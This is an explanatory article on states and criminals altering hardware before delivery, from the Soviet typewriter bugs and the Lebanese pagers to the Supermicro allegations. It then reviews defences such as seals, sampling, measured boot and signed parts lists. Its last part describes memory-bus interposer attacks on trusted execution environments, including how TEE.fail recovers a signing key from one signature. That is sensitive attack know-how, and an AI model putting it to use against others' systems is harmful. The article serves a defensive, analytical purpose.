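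Whatever the cause, the damage to the company as a whole did not last long. Cisco (2013) reported that total revenue still rose 1.8% in the October 2013 quarter, although orders take time to turn into revenue and the company expected a drop of 8% to 10% in the next quarter. A year later sales were growing again by about 1%, and Huddleston (2014), in *Cisco’s CFO is out as sales nudge forward but profits dip*, reported Cisco's biggest fiscal first quarter yet. Some customers may have left for good, but the lost spending was too small to stop total sales from recovering within a year.

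## Have other states altered hardware before it reached a buyer?

The United States is not the only country that has altered equipment before delivery. The Soviet Union bugged typewriters used by US diplomats, most likely while the machines were being shipped to the embassy, and Israel sold thousands of pagers with explosives inside to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. The evidence about France, Germany, China and Russia is thinner and comes mostly from US intelligence documents. The best-known accusation, that China planted chips on motherboards sold by the US company Supermicro, is probably wrong. Cisco's general counsel warned in 2014 that customers would turn to suppliers they believed were out of governments' reach, but given this record, such suppliers may be hard to find.

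| Case | Where the alteration took place | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet bugs in US typewriters, 1976–1984 | Most likely in transit, under customs control | Very strong: the NSA took the bugs apart |
| Israeli pagers and walkie-talkies, 2024 | At a supplier that the service controlled | Very strong: the devices exploded, and Israel's prime minister later confirmed responsibility |
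| French equipment for Senegal, 2002–2004 | Before delivery by the French service | Moderate: one secondhand source |
| German front companies, by 2005 | At suppliers that the service controlled | Good for the companies, none for any altered device |
| Chinese and Russian BIOS implants, by 2012 | Unknown | Fairly good for the implants, none for altered shipments |
| Chinese chips on Supermicro motherboards | At the factory | Weak: anonymous sources and no chip |

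### The typewriters in the Moscow embassy

In August 1983 the NSA learned that an ally had found an advanced Soviet bug in equipment at its embassy. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki 2012), the NSA's history of the episode, does not name the ally. The Crypto Museum, an online museum of cipher machines, identifies it as France, whose intelligence service had found the bug in a teleprinter in Moscow that January. NSA analysts examined the bug and concluded that there were probably more, and that the United States would be a high-priority target. In February 1984 President Reagan approved Project GUNMAN, a plan to replace the electronic equipment in the US embassy in Moscow and inspect the old machines in the United States.

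The NSA delivered about ten tons of equipment and removed about 11 tons. The ambassador told staff the exchange was an upgrade. At the agency's headquarters in Maryland, about 25 people inspected each returned item by eye, x-rayed it and compared the images with known standards. On the evening of 23 July 1984, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter. He x-rayed the whole machine and found more circuits near the keyboard. Many of the team had expected to find a bug in the cipher equipment instead.

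The next morning his colleagues argued about whether it was a bug, since some typewriters had memory, which could explain the extra circuits. They decided it probably was a bug, because so many of the circuits were inside a metal bar that ran the length of the machine and looked solid to the naked eye.

Six of the 44 typewriters in the returned shipment had bugs. Inspectors then found seven more bugged typewriters in the embassy and three in the US consulate in Leningrad, 16 in all.

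The Selectric printed with a ball that had characters all over its surface. When a typist pressed a key, a set of small metal arms turned and tilted the ball to the right character. Soviet technicians had replaced six of these arms with non-magnetic copies that had a strong magnet in the tip. Maneki describes how the bug used them:

1. The arms moved in a combination that depended on the character.
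2. Sensors in the metal bar picked up the movement of the magnets, and the bug's circuits turned it into a four-bit code.
3. The bug stored up to eight of these codes.
4. When its memory was full, it sent them to a nearby listening post in a short burst of radio.

Four bits can represent only 16 values, and a typeball had many more characters, so several characters must have shared each code. NSA analysts used probability to work out how the Soviets had likely recovered the text. The bug also missed spaces and hyphens, because the ball did not move for them. These gaps would rarely have stopped a reader from following an ordinary document.

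### How the bugs stayed hidden

The first of the 13 bugged typewriters found in the embassy was shipped to Moscow in October 1976, almost eight years before the discovery. Two more followed in April 1977 and one in November 1977. The other nine came much later, five in February 1982 and four in January 1984, a month before Reagan approved the search.

US inspectors had been looking for bugs throughout this time, often with equipment from the 1950s. The bugs transmitted in bursts too short for the older radio analysers to register, and Soviet operators could switch them off when an inspection team was nearby. The signals were also in the same frequency band as local television stations.

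Inspectors came close in 1978. They found an antenna in an embassy chimney but never worked out what it was for. That year a technician also examined typewriters, assumed that any bug would draw on the machine's power supply, and x-rayed only the motor, the switch and a capacitor. Maneki explains that the bugs of the time ran on batteries, so those parts were unchanged. (By the history's own dates, one mains-powered machine had been sent by then, so the technician may simply not have examined that one.)

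Soviet intelligence most likely fitted the bugs while customs officials held the typewriters, before they reached the embassy or consulate. This would make it interdiction, like the NSA's operations. The conclusion comes from an FBI report of March 1985 and is an inference, since nobody saw the work being done. It is plausible because engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install a bug in half an hour, and investigators found no sign that any American had helped.

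However, the FBI could not determine from inventory records when the machines had arrived or who had used them, because the State Department routinely destroyed such records every two years. The missing records make it harder to rule out tampering after delivery, for instance during a repair. Some of the later battery-powered bugs had a test point under a screw, where someone could check the batteries with a probe. The Soviets may have used the test point only before delivery, but they may also have added it because they expected to get access to the machines again.

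The NSA tried to make sure that nobody could do the same to the replacements. Staff took every item apart and recorded any oddities for comparison when the equipment came back. They coated some components with a material that would show tampering and sealed equipment in plastic bags that the Soviets could not copy. The staples on the crates had microscopic markings. The crates travelled as diplomatic cargo, which Soviet customs did not inspect, and as far as the NSA knew, nobody interfered with them. But the agency could obtain only 50 of the 250 typewriters the embassy needed, so it replaced those in the most sensitive areas first.

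### What US intelligence knew about other states

US agencies were much less certain about what other countries were doing. The Intercept reviewed a leaked 2009 National Intelligence Estimate on cyber threats, which gave the collective judgment of all the US intelligence agencies. The estimate described supply chain operations as "difficult and resource-intensive". The agencies still had high confidence that globalisation was increasing the potential for stealthy, lasting subversion of technology supply chains, but only moderate confidence that attackers would do this partly by tampering with manufacturing and using insiders.

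The agencies judged that Russia could carry out supply chain operations and that China was "probably" doing so. But they admitted that they could not reliably detect such operations, so the estimate is equally weak evidence that China and Russia were involved and that other countries were not.

The two most specific claims concern US allies, and neither came from finding an altered device. Both appear on a page about threats to computers isolated from the internet in Intellipedia, the US intelligence agencies' internal wiki. According to the page, France's foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, began delivering computers and fax equipment to Senegal's security services in 2002, and by 2004 could read everything these systems processed. The DGSE did not need to intercept the equipment because it was the supplier. The information came from "a cooperative source with indirect access", meaning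 someone who had not seen the operation firsthand. The DGSE declined to comment.

By 2005, Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had set up "a few" front companies to gain access to the supply chain for computer components. This claim is fairly reliable because US officials learned it in an official exchange with a partner service, presumably the BND itself. But the source page describes how the BND planned to use the companies and does not mention a target or an altered component. The German author Erich Schmidt-Eenboom told The Intercept that the BND had used front companies since the 1950s, typically small firms that one employee founded for a single operation.

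The Chinese and Russian material is about firmware. The BIOS malware on the 2012 wiki page seems to have come from the Chinese military and from a Russian group codenamed MAKERSMARK. Another passage lists BIOS versions from two suppliers, American Megatrends and Phoenix Technologies, as "currently compromised". If China had altered this code at the suppliers, the altered code could have reached computers from many manufacturers. But The Intercept cautioned that "compromised" might only mean that the versions had flaws known to US spies. Both companies replied that newer firmware had better protection against such attacks.

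None of this shows how the implants reached their targets. The NSA could install several of its own BIOS implants over a network, and China and Russia may have installed theirs the same way.

US agencies worried about Huawei for a different reason. A top-secret briefing noted that the company, as a subcontractor to Mitsubishi, had upgraded a transatlantic cable with one of its own routers. The NSA hacked into Huawei's communications to look for links to the Chinese military, but the press reports revealing this operation cited no evidence of such links. Access to an important cable gives a supplier an opportunity to tamper with it, which is a reason for caution but not evidence of tampering.

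### The Supermicro dispute

Bloomberg Businessweek's story of October 2018 was far more specific. It alleged that the Chinese military had hidden tiny chips, disguised as an ordinary component, on Supermicro's server motherboards during manufacture in China, according to a same-day summary by Meyer (2018), *China’s Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships*. The chips allegedly worked through the server's baseboard management controller. According to DatacenterDynamics, Bloomberg alleged that Amazon found them while it was considering buying Elemental Technologies, and that Apple found one too.

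The companies denied it in unusual detail. Apple (2018) said that it had never found malicious chips in any server, had never contacted the FBI about such an incident and was not under a gag order. It guessed that the reporters had confused the story with a 2016 incident, in which it found an infected driver on a single Supermicro server in one of its labs. Apple repeated the denial in a letter to congressional leaders. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had no reason to doubt the companies.

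Supermicro hired an investigations firm, Nardello & Co, which found no evidence for the story. The audit is not conclusive, because Supermicro paid for it and a clean sample could not rule out tampering with other boards. But the finding is consistent with what the customers said about their own servers.

Experts disagreed about whether the attack was possible. In a statement quoted by The Register (2018), Supermicro argued that an outsider would not know its designs well enough to make a hidden device communicate with the management controller. Fortune (2018) noted that China would have had to change the board's design and produce custom chips without anyone noticing them. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher, thought the attack would have worked as described, although he was sure the story was false. Joe FitzPatrick, the hardware trainer, was sceptical even though Bloomberg had quoted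 him in the article.

In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, Schneier (2018) gave two reasons for not believing Bloomberg's story. There are easier and less obvious ways to add a backdoor, and if someone had added chips to large numbers of motherboards, a photograph of one of the chips would have appeared by then.

The second reason is much stronger here than it would be against the NSA's interceptions, because factory tampering can affect so many machines. Suppose that 2,000 altered boards were in use. Apple said it had used about that many Supermicro servers for data from Topsy, a company it had bought. If each board independently had a 0.1% chance of being publicly exposed, there would be about a 14% chance that all of them stayed hidden. If each had a 1% chance, that would fall to practically zero. The boards would not be independent, since one company could find many and keep quiet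 about all of them. But Bloomberg alleged that the chips had reached more than 30 companies, all of which would have had to keep quiet.

Bloomberg published another article on the subject in February 2021. According to DatacenterDynamics, it alleged that the Pentagon had found thousands of its servers sending network data to China in 2010, that Intel had a similar incident in 2014, and that the FBI had begun monitoring a small group of Supermicro employees in 2012. US officials had supposedly left many of the servers in place to avoid alerting China. This would explain some of the official silence, but it also makes the claim difficult to test.

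Supermicro (2021) called the article "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations". It said that neither the government nor any customer had ever contacted it about these investigations, and quoted the NSA as saying it could not confirm that the new incident had occurred. The company acknowledged that an Intel employee had once raised a question, which it could not verify but had taken steps to address. That part of the story may have involved a real security problem, though not necessarily a hardware one.

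Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, thought some sort of espionage might have taken place but found the sourcing too weak to establish what had happened. Bloomberg did not repeat its claims about Apple and Amazon in the new article, but it had not retracted them either. Matt Tait, a security researcher, argued that Bloomberg should not have published such a large claim based on third- and fourth-hand sources without documents.

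As of late 2026, nobody has publicly produced one of the chips, and the central claim of the 2018 story remains unsupported. Supermicro is now involved in a separate case, which has no bearing on whether anyone altered its servers. It concerns the alleged smuggling to China of $2.5 billion in hardware containing Nvidia chips. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, reported that an investigation led by the board had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged smuggling, and that a co-founder would go on trial in 2027.

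### The pagers in Lebanon

Israel's operation against Hezbollah clearly involved altered hardware. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400, according to Reuters' *How Israel’s bulky pager fooled Hezbollah*.

L'Orient Today's *How rigged devices and front companies sparked deadly explosions in Lebanon* described pagers that reportedly had explosives added before delivery. It also relayed a New York Times finding that BAC Consulting, the Hungarian company licensed to make the pagers, was an Israeli front. This suggests that Israel supplied the pagers through its own company rather than intercepting a shipment, as had first seemed possible.

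Two retired agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, later confirmed this in CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*. They said Mossad made the pagers itself, under licence from the Taiwanese company Gold Apollo, and sold them through shell companies. By the time of the attack, Hezbollah was using about 5,000 of the pagers and had bought more than 16,000 of the walkie-talkies. Former agents have an interest in making their service look clever and careful, particularly when they describe how few bystanders they expected to hurt. Their account of the sales operation is easier to believe because Reuters found archived copies of the fake websites and battery shops that supported it.

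Mossad controlled the supplier, which gave it several advantages over an agency that intercepts parcels. It could spend years designing the whole device around the explosive, and it could choose its customers. When other people asked to buy the pager, agents quoted a high price to put them off. Shipping to a decoy address, as Cisco did, would not have protected Hezbollah, because the seller was the attacker.

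Hezbollah put the pagers through airport security scanners in February 2024 and found nothing suspicious. Each battery pack contained six grams of plastic explosive in a thin sheet between two cells, with a strip of flammable material instead of the usual metal detonator, so x-rays did not reveal the explosive.

The battery's poor performance was still a clue. The explosive and its wrapping took up about a third of the battery pack, so it held far less energy than its weight suggested, and Hezbollah noticed at some point that the batteries drained too quickly. Comparing the device with a genuine model would not have exposed the explosive, because Mossad had created this model and no harmless version was on the market. To find it, someone would have had to take a battery apart or ask why it performed so badly.

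### Cases reported in 2026

More recent reports contain little about states altering computers in transit. *Crossings in Wartime* (Keating, 2026) describes booby-trapped drone goggles that reached Russian soldiers through wartime aid networks. The goggles were meant to injure the user, so the case resembles the pager operation more than the NSA's. The article appeared in Soldier of Fortune, a magazine about military adventure, and is much weaker evidence than the material on the pagers.

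Tom's Hardware's *China allegedly intercepted UPS-shipped F-35 parts after employee missed email warning* concerns US fighter aircraft parts that a worker had sent through Hong Kong to save time. If the allegation is true, it shows that the choice of route can put a shipment within a foreign government's reach. The interception would count as interdiction only if China had also altered the parts and sent them on.

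The clearest recent case of altered electronics involved criminals. In November 2026 Google shut down a botnet, a network of infected devices under outside control, running on Android devices it had certified. Kapko (2026), in *Google shuts down global botnet running on certified Android devices*, reported that a company called Videostrong had sold television boxes and other devices with malware already installed, and that the operation had evaded Google's security tests for years. A customer who checked for Google's certification could still have received an infected device.

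## Can a buyer tell that hardware was altered in transit?

A buyer can often detect an alteration that changed a server's firmware or replaced a part that identifies itself electronically. Modern servers can report their firmware and the identities of such parts, so a buyer can test every machine it receives. A small added part that only reads the signals on a wire is much harder to detect, because it may not change anything the server can report. To find one, someone has to open the server and know what the inside should look like.

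### Seals, scales and x-rays

A seal reveals tampering only if the person who opened the box can't copy the seal. The NSA's 2013 team could copy its target's packing, so ordinary tape and printed labels would probably not have revealed the tampering. When the NSA sent equipment to the US embassy in Moscow in 1984, it used better seals, including staples with microscopic markings. A commercial seller could brush glitter varnish over the screws of a server's case, photograph the pattern and send the photograph separately. The pattern is hard to reproduce, but the buyer has to be sure that nobody has replaced the photograph as well.

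Tracked custody means keeping a record of who held the shipment and when. An unexplained stop is a reason to look more closely. However, freight is often late for innocent reasons, and a carrier that cooperated with the interception could falsify the record to hide the stop. A buyer can send its own employee with the goods, but few purchases justify the cost.

Weighing a whole server is nearly useless for detecting an implant. A 5 g implant adds only 0.02% to the weight of a 25 kg server, and a longer cable could add as much. Weighing parts separately works better, since the same implant would add 10% to a part that should weigh 50 g. But an attacker can avoid even that difference by replacing material instead of adding it.

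X-rays revealed the bugs in the embassy's typewriters but not the explosive in Hezbollah's pagers. There was no harmless version of the pagers to compare them with. An x-ray of a crowded server board is similarly hard to interpret without an image of a clean board of the same version.

Looking inside the machine would expose some of the ANT catalog's hardware. LevelBlue's *Detecting A Surveillance State*, a security company's informal thought experiment, suggests looking for a chip or board wired to the debug contacts, and for an expansion card that serves no purpose. This works only if the implant looks out of place. PC Gamer's *We're starting to get convincing counterfeit DDR5 modules* describes fake memory modules that look normal at first glance, although the "chips" on them are bare pieces of circuit board. A quick test exposes those fakes because they don't work as memory, but it wouldn't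 expose an implant, because the server would still work normally.

An altered chip could be even harder to find. In a 2012 passage quoted by The Intercept, the CIA warned that subtle changes made during design or manufacture could be impossible to detect by the practical means then available. An agency that intercepts parcels could replace the original chip with an altered one if it had one made beforehand.

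### How many servers to open

Opening and examining a server properly takes hours, so a buyer with a large order may inspect only a sample. Suppose that *k* of 1,000 servers are altered, that the buyer opens *n* at random, and that inspectors never miss an implant in a server they open. The chance of finding at least one altered server is

1 − C(1,000 − *k*, *n*) / C(1,000, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

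If one of the servers was altered, a buyer who opens 50 of them has a 5% chance of finding it. If ten were altered, the chance of finding at least one is about 40%. To raise the chance to 95%, the buyer would have to open 950 servers in the first case and about 260 in the second. Inspectors do miss things, and if they recognised an implant only half the time, opening 50 servers would give a 2.5% chance of finding the single altered one and about a 22% chance of finding at least one of ten.

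Sampling is therefore better at catching widespread factory tampering than interdiction, in which an agency may alter only one or two machines in an order. The buyer can improve its chances of finding an altered machine by opening every server intended for the most sensitive work. It should assign servers to jobs only after delivery, because an attacker who has read its plans would otherwise know which ones to alter.

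Electronic tests avoid this problem because they are cheap enough to run on every machine. The NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) recommends testing them all. It accepts random samples only until an organisation has fully automated its tests.

### Comparing and signing firmware

One electronic test is to copy the firmware from a new server and compare it with a clean copy from the manufacturer. This could expose an altered BIOS like the one that carried DEITYBOUNCE. But when software on the server makes the copy, it relies on the same system that the implant may control, and a good implant could supply the original version. An engineer can avoid this by opening the server and reading the chip with a separate device. The engineer then has to ignore settings and serial numbers, which differ between unaltered machines, and repeat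 the work for every other component that has firmware.

Signed boot makes the server do some of this checking itself. The manufacturer signs its code with a private key, and the server refuses to run code without a valid signature. UEFI Secure Boot, the most common form, checks the software that the firmware loads, such as the first part of the operating system, but not the firmware itself. Intel machines can check the firmware with Boot Guard, which Intel (2026) describes as hardware-based boot integrity. Boot Guard checks the first firmware code before the processor runs it, so someone who rewrites the BIOS chip can't simply remove the check.

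Signed boot stops code that someone changed without the manufacturer's key. It may not stop a genuine old version with a known flaw, because the manufacturer signed that version too. An agency could install the old version during an interception and exploit the flaw after delivery. Trammell Hudson, the firmware researcher, told The Intercept that many systems never receive firmware updates after they ship, so a flaw can stay useful to attackers for years. A buyer can remedy this fairly easily by installing the latest firmware on arrival, though an implant already in control might interfere with the update.

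### What measured boot records

Measured boot keeps a record of the code that a server ran, which the buyer can check from another computer. The record is stored in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor. Software can't write a value of its choice into the relevant part of the TPM. It can only add to the existing value, using this rule:

**new value = hash(old value followed by hash of the next component)**

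A hash function turns data of any length into a number of fixed length. Even a tiny change to the data gives a completely different number. As the server starts, it hashes each piece of code and adds the result to the record before running that code.

In a toy version with two-digit numbers, the new value is the last two digits of (7 × the old value + the component's hash). The genuine firmware has the hash 23, and someone has replaced it with firmware whose hash is 24.

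| Stage | Genuine firmware | Changed firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After the firmware (23 or 24) | 23 | 24 |
| After the boot loader (41) | 02 | 09 |
| After the operating system (68) | 82 | 31 |

The boot loader and operating system are the same in both columns, but the final values differ because each value depends on all the earlier ones. An attacker could beat the toy version by choosing a later component that brings the result back to 82. Nobody has published a practical way to do this with SHA-256, a real hash function with 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

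During attestation, the buyer sends the server a random number. The TPM signs that number together with the recorded values, and the buyer compares the values with the ones the manufacturer expects. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing a report saved before the alteration.

The result depends on the code that makes the first measurement. If altered firmware measures itself, it can add 23 to the record instead of 24, and the final value will be 82. So a part that the firmware can't change has to measure the firmware first.

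Measured boot does not detect a passive part attached to a wire. If someone adds a probe that copies signals passing between two chips, the firmware, boot loader and operating system still have the hashes 23, 41 and 68, and the final value is still 82. The TPM signs an accurate report that contains no sign of the probe.

An attacker could also target the wires around the TPM. On servers the TPM is typically an add-on module, so hardware placed on its connection could interfere with messages from the processor. Intel sells processors with a built-in TPM and advertises that this rules out attacks on the connection. But built-in TPMs usually keep their saved data in a flash chip elsewhere on the motherboard, and *Hello Again* (2026) describes a custom circuit board that attacks the wires to that chip. The researchers used the board against the protection that stops someone from restoring old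 saved data on Intel and AMD machines. Restoring old data can erase the record of failed PIN guesses and let an attacker keep guessing. They demonstrated the attack on a laptop's motherboard, and guessing a PIN is different from forging a boot record, but the attack shows that a TPM inside the processor can still depend on wires outside it.

### Signed lists of parts

A server's firmware can be genuine even if someone has replaced its network card. To catch this, a manufacturer can sign a list of the machine's parts before shipping it. Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested this approach on laptops and servers. Among the threats they considered was an adversary who intercepts hardware from a legitimate supplier and modifies or replaces it. The process works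 roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer records the machine's serial number, components and firmware details.
2. It signs the record and ties it to a secure part of that particular machine, such as the TPM.
3. After delivery, the buyer checks the signature and confirms that the record belongs to this machine.
4. Software lists the components that are actually present and compares them with the record.
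5. The buyer can repeat the comparison while the machine is in use.

Dell, HPE and Intel supplied verification tools for the project. Seagate supplied hard drives that could attest to their firmware, a useful defence against implants like IRATEMONK. The NSA, which ran the load stations, contributed an open-source program called HIRS that checks the signed list, and two NSA employees worked on the guide. A suspicious foreign buyer can inspect the program's code or use a manufacturer's tool instead, but can't know whether the NSA has methods that the checks don't cover.

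The list should catch a different network card, a missing drive or an extra expansion card that the server detects. It may miss an original card with altered firmware, if the card still reports the expected model and serial number. It will also miss a chip that provides no identifying data, because the comparison software can't detect it. Diamond and colleagues excluded any protection that a customer can't verify electronically, so seals and x-rays were out of scope. They also warned that some of the tools were still proofs of concept and that users would run into gaps.

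In September 2023, the NSA advised buyers to use this approach. According to its guide, the receiving department should confirm that Secure Boot is on, that the TPM works, and that the signed list, called a platform certificate, matches the machine. By then, most makers of servers, laptops and desktops offered these certificates, some only as an option. A reseller that changes a machine should add its own signed record of the change, because otherwise a legitimate memory upgrade would look like tampering.

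The guide also recommends testing new machines on an isolated network, which would stop a beacon from calling out over the buyer's connection during the test. It advises buyers to treat a machine that fails as defective and return it. That is sensible for a counterfeit part, but a buyer who suspects a spy agency altered the server should keep it and have it examined, because returning it could send the only evidence back through the same delivery route.

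The NSA listed three promising future technologies. The first was a manufacturer-signed list of expected firmware hashes, which buyers could compare with their measured-boot records. The second was a set of features beyond Secure Boot that protect a machine's firmware, detect changes to it and restore it. The third was components that support standard security protocols such as SPDM, which lets drives, memory modules, network cards and other internal components prove their identity and attest to their firmware. A component with its own secret key is much harder to imitate than one that only reports a serial number, but SPDM can't make a passive wire tap identify itself.

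### Three implants from 2008 in a modern server

Suppose an agency tried three of the ANT catalog's methods on a new server with all of these protections switched on. The original implants wouldn't fit, but the agency could build modern equivalents.

An altered BIOS like DEITYBOUNCE's would probably fail. The processor would reject the changed code at startup, and if the code did run, the measured-boot values should differ from the expected ones. To succeed, the NSA would need a flaw in genuine firmware, the manufacturer's signing key, or a server with the checks left off. Each is possible but would be much harder to arrange than plugging in a USB stick, which was all DEITYBOUNCE required.

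An implant on the debug port, like GODSURGE, has a better chance of escaping detection. If the manufacturer has locked the port, the implant can't control the processor. If the port is open, the implant can change the code in memory after the server has checked and measured its firmware. The signed boot would succeed and the recorded values would be correct. The parts list would probably match too, since the implant connects to bare contacts and doesn't have to identify itself. The buyer's best chance of finding it would be to open the case and look for something attached to the contacts.

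Whether electronic checks would expose an altered connector depends on what it does. An implant like COTTONMOUTH-I attacks the computer through USB, so it may have to appear as a USB device. LevelBlue therefore suggests checking the computer's device list for anything unexpected. FIREWALK's network socket could copy traffic without appearing on any list or changing any firmware, so electronic checks would probably not expose it. An x-ray might, if the buyer had a normal socket for comparison. Encrypting all traffic before it reached the socket would hide the contents from the implant, but not which machines were communicating or when. The buyer could also search for the implant's radio signal, but the implant might transmit only occasionally, as the Soviet typewriter bugs did.

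Modern protections work best against firmware implants, which the NSA seems to have relied on in 2008. They do much less to stop added hardware, which is more expensive and can't be installed over the internet. Physical access may therefore be worth more now than in 2008 to an agency that wants to get into a well-protected server.

### The missing reference machine

Most of these checks compare a server with something the buyer believes to be clean. Joe FitzPatrick, the hardware security trainer, told The Intercept that being sure hardware is clean would require destructive testing against a "gold standard", and that defining one is "difficult to impossible". Manufacturers change suppliers and revise boards during production, so two unaltered servers of the same model may differ. Even the NSA's inspectors weren't sure at first that the extra circuits in the embassy typewriter were a bug.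 Destructive testing also leaves the server unusable. If the server passes, the buyer can be more confident about the rest of its factory batch, but not about another server that someone may have intercepted separately.

Signed parts lists partly answer FitzPatrick's objection. The manufacturer knows which components it put in each server, so each machine can be checked against its own list, and two versions of the same model can both pass. But the list can include only what the manufacturer recorded, which is usually each component's identity rather than a description of every circuit inside it.

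A buyer can also compare servers from the same order. If an agency altered one of 20, that server may stand out even if nobody has a perfect reference. This would fail if the agency altered all 20 in the same way, and it would raise false alarms if the manufacturer had changed a supplier partway through the order. Similarly, Diamond and colleagues let customers record their own baseline, which can reveal later changes but treats anything already present as normal.

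According to The Intercept, the security researcher Nicholas Weaver argued that US government computers should depend only on the processor for their integrity, and that US companies should make that processor in the United States. China could then safely make the other parts, he said, because a malicious motherboard could not compromise the system. He gave Apple's iPhone and Intel's Boot Guard as existing examples of this approach.

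Weaver's proposal makes the reference problem much smaller, since one chip is easier to control than a whole server. FitzPatrick's other warning still applies, because even perfect hardware can run vulnerable firmware. The processor also has to store most of its data in separate memory modules, so it must properly encrypt everything it sends them to keep a compromised motherboard from reading the data.

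### Cheap hardware on the memory bus

Server processors from Intel and AMD already offer such encryption. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a virtual machine (a software-based computer that shares a server with others). The processor encrypts the protected memory and can sign an attestation that the customer's code is running inside this protection. Cloud companies use these features to assure customers that even the server's operator can't see their data.

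In autumn 2025, three experiments defeated these protections with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Type of memory | Hardware cost | What the interposer did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirected memory access | Read SGX-protected data; broke AMD's attestation |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Copied encrypted traffic | Extracted an SGX attestation key |
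| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Copied encrypted traffic | Extracted Intel attestation keys and signing keys from an AMD-protected machine |

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. Its interposer manipulated electrical signals so that two memory addresses led to the same physical location. An attacker could then use an address they were allowed to access to reach data the processor was supposed to protect. Intel and AMD had issued software fixes for BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), a cheap DDR4 interposer evaded the startup check for duplicate addresses. An interposer can behave normally at startup and begin redirecting addresses later, so passing the check is weak evidence of how the hardware will behave afterwards.

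The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks relied only on eavesdropping and exploited the way the processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result as long as the key doesn't change. An eavesdropper can't read the data directly but can recognise it when it appears again.

That was enough to recover a secret key. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, explain how they watched a processor sign an attestation. The signing program filled a table with precomputed values and then looked up entries according to successive pieces of a secret one-time number, *k*. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each entry and saw which ones the program read. If the table had 32 entries, for example, each lookup would reveal five bits of *k*. In this type of signature, two public numbers *r* and *s* satisfy

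*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*

where *h* is the hash of the message, *d* is the private key and *n* is a public constant. Someone who knows *k* can rearrange this to get the private key:

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*sk* − *h*) mod *n*

A single signature was therefore enough to recover the key. The key came from an Intel machine whose official status was fully up to date, and the researchers could use it to sign false attestations for unprotected software. They could also present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, so a customer would have believed a graphics processor was running in its protected mode when it wasn't.

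Chuang and colleagues used basic equipment (tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand electronics), although earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. WireTap also used readily available second-hand parts, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. WireTap slowed the memory traffic to make it easier to record, and extracted its key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

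Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the TEE.fail attack needs control of the operating system's kernel as well as physical access. The interposer could watch only one of at least 16 memory channels, so the researchers changed the kernel to put the data they wanted on that channel. A dishonest server operator already has this control, but an agency that intercepts a parcel would lose it once the buyer installed a clean system.

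TEE.fail also used a logic analyser, a laboratory instrument that would be hard to hide in a delivered server. But an agency might not need to hide anything, because it could in principle run its own operating system at the workshop, extract the attestation key, remove the interposer and send on a server with no added parts. An inspection on delivery would then find nothing. If the agency later got software onto the server, it could use the key to claim falsely that the buyer's data was still protected. A processor update that changed the key might make the stolen one useless. Nobody has reported such an operation, and the experiments did not break the separate TPM keys used for measured boot.

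Battering RAM's interposer is small, so an attacker could more plausibly leave it inside a server. According to SecurityWeek, the attack's developers thought someone could realistically carry it out by tampering with memory modules during manufacturing or shipping. KU Leuven mentioned government surveillance of the kind Snowden revealed, and said the attack leaves no trace. It may leave none in the server's software, but the interposer is a physical object that someone can find.

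The manufacturers did not dispute the results. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel acknowledged that the method extended to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, but repeated that it does not design its protection to withstand such physical attacks. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and announced no plans for a fix. This is consistent with what both companies had promised, but they exclude the very attacks that concern a buyer worried about interdiction.

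Intel told the researchers that it couldn't change the encryption with a processor update. The older SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption on every write. Intel stopped doing this when it moved SGX to servers, where it wanted to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. Restoring the old protection at that scale would require new hardware and, according to Chuang and colleagues, more research.

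Later work has found more ways around these protections, some without any added hardware. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described a software attack that extracts the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. In August, *DisARMed* (Henes, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) showed how duplicate memory addresses can be used to attack Arm processors from an ordinary program. InfoQ (2026) reported an attack that works out how an AMD memory controller arranges its addresses, then reads and writes protected areas, including the memory reserved for System Management Mode, where DEITYBOUNCE and IRONCHEF once ran. A valid attestation is still worth having because it forces an attacker to do more work, but on several recent processors it no longer proves that the protection is intact.

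Some services have responded by checking where a processor is. Chuang and colleagues reported that users were starting to accept attestations only from recognised cloud sites, or from particular processors known to be in secure buildings. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation should endorse its own machines, and argues that guarded data centres are safer because someone has to install an interposer directly. That argument assumes the attacker has to get into the building, which would not be necessary if the interposer was already in the server when it arrived.

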